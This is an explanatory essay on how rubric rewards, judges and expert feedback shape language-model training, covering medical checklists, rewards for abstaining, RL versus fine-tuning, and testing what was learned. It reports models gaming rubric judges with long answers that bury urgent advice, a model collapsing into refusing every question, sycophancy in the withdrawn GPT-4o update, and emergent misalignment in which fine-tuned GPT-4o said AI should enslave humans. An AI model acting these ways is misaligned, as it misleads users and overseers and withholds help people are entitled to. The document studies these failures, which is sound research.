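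Because physicians can't check a list for every question, the team looked for patterns in the corrected checklists. They sorted the criteria by the urgency of the case, the kind of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, then condensed them into 119 principles with physicians' help. One principle for cases that need an examination is to state the limits of online advice, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a safe next step. GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into a checklist for each question, including 16,872 questions that no physician had reviewed.

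On the original 7,034 questions, these checklists worked about as well as the ones physicians had corrected individually. This suggests that much of what the model learned was general. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.1 could add medical facts of its own when it turned a principle into criteria.

The runs also usually stopped improving within 20 steps, or about 10,000 rollouts, which is very little time to learn new medicine. Training with the physicians' checklists even raised the score on creative-writing prompts, which had nothing to do with medicine, from 13.2% to 55.3%. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to better instruction following. But a language model judged the writing, so part of the gain may be due to greater length and tidier layout.

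### Higher scores, worse answers

A model's HealthBench score can rise while its answers get seriously worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions, using checklists of about 30 criteria generated by language models. It then scored the model's answers on two kinds of criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which training did not use.

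Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Both changes occurred in every run. Appropriateness also fell by more than half in a model with 8 billion parameters. On MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, the smaller model dropped from 65.2% to 62.6%, so the longer lists of medical content in its answers did not reflect better knowledge.

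After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One required the answer not to bury the referral. In another example, advice to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters.

The size of the decline depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the scores above, but only 8 when scored by a model from the same family as the training judge. The direction is more certain, because two judges that compared answers without any checklist both chose the untrained model more often in medicine, in 66% and 94% of clear decisions.

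*ClinAlign* reports only total HealthBench scores, so a similar decline might have gone unnoticed. Its short runs don't rule one out, because in a repeat of the other experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. But physicians had checked the criteria in *ClinAlign*, and the model's score for safety and ethics improved. Testing the model on the consensus criteria would help show whether a similar decline occurred.

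To find out which changes raised the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. On a 100-point scale, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding an unnecessary, risky medical test (+0.3) or deleting the most important advice (−0.9) barely changed it. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning added 1.1 points, so effects of about one point mean little. An answer that lost its most important advice but mentioned one more relevant item could therefore still score higher than the original.

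Useful additions raised the reward even more. In medicine, relevant material that no criterion had asked for added 22.7 points, probably because longer discussions meet more criteria by chance. In science, where criteria often require a calculation or derivation, just naming an item did not raise the reward, but adding material still did. Appropriateness also fell in science, by 11 points on a different set of criteria.

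### Judge errors and missing criteria

Part of the problem may be that judges overlook missing content. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived. The answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but still received credit.

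A judge with this weakness would barely lower the reward when the key advice was removed. This could partly explain the deletion test result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, although that experiment used a different judge. Some of the credits may be correct, since GPT-5.5 could have left traces of the required content in the answers.

Expert criteria don't prevent such errors. Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on HealthBench with the same two judges. The training reward rose in both cases, while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

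Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish judge errors from gaps in the checklist. If a checklist leaves out something important, an answer can get worse even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. To test for this, they compared the original medical model with the one trained using their strong judge. Three leading AI models judged pairs of answers, once with the checklist and once without.

They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Poor marking by the training judge is unlikely to be the main reason for this reversal, because in a separate test the judge agreed with medical experts about as well as the three leading models did.

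The same three models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklist. After training, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Correctness may have fallen because the answers had become 2.8 times as long, rather than because the model had forgotten facts. The scale counted errors, with 7 points for none, 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four, so longer answers would tend to score lower even if the same share of their claims was false.

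Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort nearly 13,000 criteria from this experiment. Those that reward the presence of a fact, warning or format made up 90.2% of the total weight. During training, the model's answers went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%. The share met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, those that reward presence make up a smaller share of the weight, 76.1%.

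This imbalance is hard to avoid because the historian can list six things that a good answer about Tordesillas should mention, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add.

### Other ways to combine the marks

The team behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* places more blame on the weighted sum. With a weighted sum, an easy criterion adds as much to the reward as a hard one of equal weight. Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets the points for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

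$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

$I_k$ is a group of criteria and $W_k$ is their total weight. If the answer fails any criterion in the group, the product is zero. (For criteria that describe a fault, $1-s_i$ replaces $s_i$.)

This changes which improvements are worth making. If an answer meets each criterion with an independent probability $p_i$, then raising that probability changes the expected reward by

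$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\ne i} p_j.$$

In a group of five criteria, if the model meets each of the first four half the time, meeting the fifth adds on average only a sixteenth of the group's points. If it always meets the first four, meeting the fifth adds all the points. The model gains little from meeting easy criteria in a group that it will fail anyway.

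ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that rules out credit for the whole group. One such condition could be delaying urgent care. In the editing experiment, adding an unnecessary test now lowered the reward by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points.

The table shows how several versions of the reward affected the 4-billion-parameter model.

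| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
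| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way marks are combined matters. Shorter answers alone made almost no difference. Neither did tripling the weight of critical criteria, which left appropriateness at 25.3. Giving the whole checklist one overall mark worked as well as ProRubric, which suggests that strict grouping isn't essential. None of the methods that helped scores every criterion separately and adds up the results.

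But the checklist's criteria matter too. The added criterion was that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. It raised appropriateness by 8.2 points with the weighted sum, almost as much as grouping did. ProRubric with this criterion recovered about three fifths of the loss. The results therefore support both explanations, that the marks were combined poorly and that the criteria had gaps.

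ProRubric alone still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. One reason is that the group scores are added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing another. In the Tordesillas example, the historian might put the year and the crowns in one group and the other five details in a second, and give each group five points. The long wrong answer would then lose its lead, but it would still tie with the short correct one at 0.5.

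*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mistakes from omissions by marking each criterion 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. In the paper's experiment, this change raised the HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4. With the historian's original weights, the long answer would lose four points for writing 1493 and score 0.2, below the short answer's 0.5. However, the judge has to identify 1493 as wrong, not just 1494 as missing.

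Fan and Yoon instead had the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and is supported by the evidence. They used only the lowest score. Combined with other changes, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler method in *Rubric Dropout*. They randomly left out about 30% or 50% of the checklist's criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a question, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn points every time. Without dropout, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined.

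With half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 2 points higher on HealthBench Hard and 7 points higher on a science test. The best scores during training hardly changed in medicine, so dropout mainly limited the later decline. Dropout also removes criteria regardless of which one is decisive, so the long answer about Tordesillas gets full marks when the year is left out.

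### Facts, coverage or clinical judgement

The judge is given the checklist but the model isn't, so training can reinforce a fact named in a criterion only if the model writes it, as with other rewards. Results from tests of medical knowledge are consistent with this. The table compares GPT-5 Mini, one of the models that helped write the checklists, with the 4-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues trained.

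| Test | Before training | After training | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | 37.7 |
| MedXpertQA (difficult medical questions) | 16.6 | 17.0 | 45.1 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 57.5 | 59.1 | 80.6 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 78.4 | 79.5 | 89.7 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 73.8 |

After training, the small model slightly outscored GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench Hard but was far behind on most of the knowledge tests. Its HealthBench score rose sixfold with almost no gain in general medical knowledge. The knowledge tests could have missed a few new facts, because they didn't specifically cover the facts in the training criteria.

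The improvement looks more like the model learning what kinds of material a medical answer usually contains and including more of it. Results from Mahmoud and colleagues support this. When the original model had the checklist in its prompt, it earned about 75% of the available reward in medicine and 65% in science. In the runs with the weak judge, training never brought the model to those levels without the checklist. The original model could already write most of what the criteria required when it was shown them, and training taught it to anticipate some of them. But the checklist also gave the model any facts stated in the criteria, so this result can't show whether it already knew those facts.

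Such a habit can be useful because a patient may not think to ask about warning signs, and the principles in *ClinAlign* could teach a model to mention them in many situations. But clinical judgement also involves deciding what to leave out and which advice must come first. On the consensus criteria, the model did worse at this after training with the weighted-sum reward. The untrained model's better score partly reflects short, cautious answers that missed many other requirements, so it isn't a measure of expert judgement either.

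Example answers may teach this kind of judgement better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model that learned from the best of six answers rose from 54.1 to 66.3 for appropriateness, even though a checklist had selected those answers. A complete answer shows the model what to put first and when to stop, which a total score can't do. However, training also lowered the model's MedQA score by 5.7 points.

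Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Lyu and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, whose HealthBench Hard score rose from 15.0% to 33.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judge errors grew by about the same amount when they trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. AI judges produced all the checklist scores for the trained models, so it is still uncertain how practising physicians would rate the answers.

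## Patterns that carry over to new cases

Experts can review only a tiny fraction of the questions that a model will receive, so much of the value of their feedback depends on how the model handles the rest. Some lessons carry over. Training on marked trivia questions improved recall on unmarked ones, and training with physicians' checklists raised scores for creative writing. The historian's verdicts might also teach a model when to answer "I don't know" to a question about a date, or how to work out an answer it has never seen, but they might equally teach it to agree with whoever is asking.

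### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose the historian gives 1 point for the right date, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong date. If the model's answer is right with probability $q$, answering earns on average

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - c(1-q) = (1+c)\,q - c.$$

Declining earns 0, so answering pays only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. If the model has a 60% chance of being right about Tordesillas, answering earns 0.2 points on average with a penalty of 1 and loses 0.6 with a penalty of 3.

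*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes printing this rule in test questions, with a confidence target $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) Most tests have no penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines mark answers right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". With $c=0$, a guess can only raise the expected score, so training a model to score high on such tests trains it to guess.

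A historian who marks answers only as right or wrong does the same. Having her compare answers helps only a little more. She would prefer "1494" to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to "1493", but she would rank them this way however large or small the penalty for a wrong answer, so her ranking doesn't determine how sure the model should be before it answers. Someone has to decide how bad each mistake is, which also takes expertise because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong date.

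### How copying answers can teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning has a built-in problem with facts. In his example, reported by The Decoder, if the training data asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the model has stored the answer, it learns to give the answer it has stored. If the data asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off and the model has not stored it, the model learns to produce a title without any basis. The person who writes the answers can't see what the model has stored, so they can't leave out the harmful examples.

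Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considers the second case. The model might memorise the pair, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it generalises from the pair, it learns to make things up. In reinforcement learning, invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model does better by relying on what it has stored or declining to answer. According to Schulman, example answers can teach the model how to express doubt, and rewards can then teach it when to express it. Goldberg adds that a model that never writes "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so developers may have to start with some examples of that answer.

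The evidence for this argument is mixed. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts did make models less accurate about familiar ones, but the experiments with invented places suggested that interference between similar names was a likelier cause than a habit of guessing. In a comment on Goldberg's post, one reader objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper showed more hallucination after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone. Another replied that this was true only for the largest model.

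Schulman's argument depends on a reward that distinguishes invented answers from true ones. But InstructGPT's rewards came from a model of human preferences, and Schulman himself warned that such feedback favours "what's convincing, what sounds right".

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward in *TruthRL*. They used GRPO with a penalty of 1 to train 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with known answers. No experts judged the answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B without a search tool, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets not used in training.

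| Training | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Rewards for right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers made false answers much more common, as Schulman predicted. Reinforcement learning that scored answers only as right or wrong also increased false answers by ten points, because the model stopped declining to answer. Reinforcement learning helped only when a wrong answer scored lower than no answer.

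The share of correct answers was 5.7 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, and about one point lower than with the untrained model. The drop can be larger on hard questions. On MuSiQue, where questions take several steps, the Qwen model's false answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its correct answers fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

Teaching "I don't know" by example carried over poorly to new questions. The team made the training data for the fine-tuned version in the third row by sampling 256 answers to each question and using "I don't know" as the target answer when none was correct. On GSM8K, a school maths test, a model trained this way declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right, slightly more than the untrained model's 83.0%, and gave fewer false answers.

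The difference makes sense given how GRPO works. Suppose a group of rollouts contains $n_c$ correct answers, $n_w$ wrong ones and at least one "I don't know". Declining scores 0, so it gets a positive advantage when the group's average reward is negative, which happens when $c\,n_w > n_c$. This is the same as

$$\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w} < \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold from the expected reward applies here too, but to the model's success rate instead of its confidence. Training makes the model decline the Tordesillas question more often if most of its attempts are wrong, and answer it if most are right. Nobody has to list the facts the model knows. But to decline the right new questions, the model has to detect which ones it would get wrong.

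This training can also make a model refuse too often. *TruthRL*'s fixed rewards were stable in its own experiments, but *KARL* (2026) describes how such rewards can lead to collapse. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and refusals, and each of these groups reinforces refusing. If the model soon declines every question, all rewards are equal and it cannot learn to answer again.

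### The cost of caution

Developers can directly set the balance between answering and declining. If declining earns $a$ points instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ on CRAG, with search results in the prompt and the penalty $c$ kept at 1.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
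| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of false ones. About 63% of the removed answers were therefore correct, which is between the two thresholds, as expected under the rule. The step from 25% to 50% fits the rule less well. Only 13% of the answers removed in that step were correct, so the model with the 25% threshold had been answering questions that it should have declined even under its own rule.

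*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers across several models and datasets. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the reward for each question according to how much the rollouts agreed. Their method kept the original accuracy but beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets.

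Longer answers need a different measure, because a biography can contain forty true claims and two false ones. Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, is the natural choice, but rewarding it alone favours saying little. A single true claim scores 100%, while ten claims with one mistake score 90%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore combines precision with rewards for detail and relevance. In long answers, caution leads to missing detail, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

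### One model for several thresholds

A physician may want 90% certainty about a dose but accept 50% for a reading suggestion. Earlier attempts to train a single model to handle all such thresholds failed. The prompt included the user's threshold and the penalty changed with it, but the model declined to answer equally often whatever the threshold was.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with six wrong answers and two refusals, a penalty of 1 gives the refusals an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. A penalty of 9 gives the same numbers, because the standard deviation grows along with the penalty. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and refusals preserve the difference between the penalties, and these groups were rare.

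To fix this, the team subtracted the mean without dividing. The refusals then get 0.75 with a penalty of 1 and 6.75 with a penalty of 9. Since very large penalties would dominate training, the team also multiplied all rewards for a target $p$ by $(1-p)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during the run. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change the threshold.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with this method on maths and Wikipedia-based questions. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49% across eight tests, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong.

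The model still missed the 90% accuracy target on average, mainly on questions about obscure facts. On HotpotQA, which was part of the training data, its accuracy averaged 1 percentage point below the target. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks about obscure facts, it fell 38 points short, almost as far as the model trained only on whether answers were right or wrong (39). The new model lost fewer points overall on SimpleQA-Verified, probably because it declined to answer more often, but most of the answers it did give were false. A model with 30 billion parameters did little better.

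He and colleagues point out that errors on SimpleQA mostly reflect missing knowledge, which leaves fewer solvable questions to pick out. Yet a model that declined whenever it lacked the knowledge would have declined nearly all of the questions. Wei and colleagues had more success with the hardest CRAG questions, where their model declined 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly. But those questions came from the same collection as the training questions and included search results. The habit of declining carries over, but models' judgement of when to decline seems weakest for obscure facts, many of which only an expert could correct.

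### Learning a rule or its examples

The historian also wants to teach skills, such as working out a date from the documents. A model that has learned a skill should still be able to use it when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by changing the rules after training.

In their card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. The table shows success under the new rules, with navigation scored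 step by step.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game with pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, while fine-tuning hurt. The title still slightly overstates the contrast. Reinforcement learning gained only about three points in the card game, and the collapse in navigation after fine-tuning may not mean that the model lost its sense of direction, because a model that has practised writing "north" thousands of times may keep writing it when the prompt asks for "left". The reinforcement-learning runs also allowed several attempts with comments from the checking program, and needed some fine-tuning first to make the output format reliable.

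The choice of training examples matters as well as the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites work in which small models reasoned better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning, and proposes to close the remaining gap between the two methods by selecting examples more carefully. An expert who corrects answers can also help by varying the cases. If all her examples concern fifteenth-century treaties, the model is less likely to learn a rule that applies to other subjects.

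### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an efficiency improvement as solving a problem more often than before, and a capability expansion as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts.

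A language model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely words. With unlimited attempts, it would eventually write any solution, so expansion in the literal sense almost never happens. Researchers therefore test for expansion within a chosen number of attempts, and whether they find it can depend on that number.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. The team concluded that training had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but had lost some rarer ones.

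*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, reported the opposite after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded every time on some tasks where the original model had failed on every attempt.

These results are compatible. The comparison by Yue and colleagues shows how typical training runs affected problems that the original model could sometimes solve, but it doesn't rule out that longer training on other tasks could do more. The failures in *ProRL* don't prove that the ability was absent, since a model with a success rate of just over 1% could still fail 256 times in a row. But for any practical purpose, a model that goes from 1% to 100% has gained a new ability.

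Newer work supports both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. Because it could already solve these problems some of the time, they are a poor test of whether training adds new abilities. In a separate run, the team continued training for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even by a lenient measure. The team regards this as a modest but real gain in reasoning, on top of a larger improvement in format.

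*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to deliberately extend the range of problems a model can solve. The team used many samples to find problems just beyond the model's reach, then gave it a little guidance from a teacher on those problems. Some attempts then succeeded, and rewards made the approach introduced by the teacher dependable. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose more consistently than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An expert's hint could serve the same purpose as the teacher's guidance, although the studies in this dispute took their rewards from answer keys and programs rather than experts' verdicts.

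### Why a fact is different from a skill

Results about reasoning only partly apply to facts. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it succeeds about once in nine attempts, and training with rewards can then improve it further. The full solution may be new to the model even though every step was familiar.

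A model can't work out the name of a treaty's witness through such steps. Nothing else it knows leads to Diogo Pais, and practice on other treaties doesn't make him a more likely guess. So *ProRL*'s success with puzzles gives no reason to expect that rewards could teach the name. The finding by Yue and colleagues applies better here because it resembles the recall experiments, where training mostly made the model reliably give answers it could already produce.

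A model can infer some facts from others it has stored. It might work out the year of a treaty from the reigns of the kings who signed it, for example, so a model that reasoned better would give more correct dates without having stored any new ones.

### Learning to agree

Feedback can also teach a pattern that nobody wanted, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* traces sycophancy to preference data that gives too much weight to supportive, confident answers and too little to accurate ones. The lecture cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The preference data came mainly from crowd workers, who often can't check a specialist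 claim.

Mistakes like these become a rule because they all point the same way. Imagine comparisons in which the user states a belief, one answer agrees with it and the other disagrees. Users are right 80% of the time. A rater who misses half of the users' mistakes will choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time. If the reward model can't check the facts itself, the formula for fitting it to comparisons gives agreement a lead of

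$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{disagree}} = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2.$$

The historian, who makes no mistakes, would choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, which still gives it a lead of 1.4. Expertise therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a reward model that doesn't know the dates can predict most of her verdicts from agreement alone.

Choosing different cases helps more. If users are wrong in half of the comparisons the expert reviews, agreement with the user no longer predicts her choice, and the lead of agreeing answers falls to zero. With the careless rater, that lead would still be 1.1. This may also be why researchers could not subtract sycophancy from a reward model without making it less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right.

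### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had begun to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

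The clicks came from ordinary users. OpenAI's expert testers, who were experienced model designers and not specialists in medicine or history, tried out the finished model before its release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem. The automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

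The experts' doubts didn't affect the rewards or the release, so their judgement neither caused nor prevented the fault. The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same approval as the clicks used to reward the model. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when the numbers look good.

### Broad effects of narrow training

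Sycophancy resembles the feedback that produced it, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of training can spread much further. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were clearly harmful or hostile, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

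The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain this. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported similar effects from other narrow data, including bad medical advice.

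The researchers deliberately wrote or selected these examples to be harmful, and nearly every example in a training set was bad. The experiments give no reason to think that a model would become hostile because a historian occasionally approved the wrong year by mistake among hundreds of good answers. They are more relevant to a developer who collects wrong answers on purpose, for instance to teach a model to find errors. The result with the security class suggests that the training text should make clear why the wrong answer is there.

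## How to test what was learned

Suppose the historian extends her Tordesillas review to 500 questions, each about the date of a different treaty. For each question, she writes a checklist with three criteria: the right year, a citation of the treaty's own text, and no more than sixty words. The developer trains the model on these checklists with GRPO and lets it use a search tool. Afterwards, its answers to the 500 questions meet far more of the criteria.

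This improvement fits all four explanations. Here "sources" means only which documents to cite for the reviewed treaties, and the general rule is to look up a treaty's text before dating it. For each explanation, the table shows the results to expect if it alone is true. "Better" and "same" compare the trained model with the original, and new treaties are ones the historian never reviewed.

| Test | Dates | Sources | Presentation | General rule |
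|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed treaties, reworded questions, no search | Better | Same | Same | Same |
| Reviewed treaties, reversed questions or inferences, no search | Better, if the model can use the date freely | Same | Same | Same |
| Right year among many samples from the original model | Common if training improved recall, rare if the date is new | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
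| New treaties, no search | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| New treaties, with search | Same | Same | Same | Better |
| Cited page supports the year, reviewed treaties | Same | Better | Same | Better |
| Cited page supports the year, new treaties | Same | Same | Same | Better |
| Historian's preference once both answers have the same form | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Original model, with a prompt that asks for the new behaviour | Falls short | May match | Matches | Often matches |
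| Invented treaties that were among the 500, no search | Better | Same | Same | Same |

A real model will probably have learned a mixture, so the developer needs the size of each change as well as its direction.

### Using the fact in other ways

Rewording a question is the easiest test to run, and it shows whether the model learned more than a reply to one exact wording. Reversing the question ("Which treaty did Spain and Portugal sign in June 1494?") is a harder test. Because of the reversal curse, a model that fails it may still have learned to give the date when asked about the treaty.

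A question that requires an inference is useful only if the wrong year and the right year lead to different answers. "How many years after Columbus first reached the Americas did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?" works, because the wrong year, 1493, gives one and the right year, 1494, gives two. "Who was pope when they signed it?" doesn't work, because Alexander VI was pope in both years. If the model fails, it may lack the date of the voyage or make a mistake in subtraction. The developer should therefore also ask for each part separately, and ask similar questions about dates the model has always given correctly.

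Most research on such consequences comes from knowledge editing, where researchers directly change a model's weights to replace or add a fact. Earlier benchmarks checked whether the edited model gave the new answer when the question was reworded and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also tested facts that follow from the new one. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. One example edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

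| What the test checks | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is now a sibling of Carminowe |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
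| Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same |

The team tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results but still left much room for improvement. MQuAKE, another benchmark from the same period, tests only questions that take several steps to answer.

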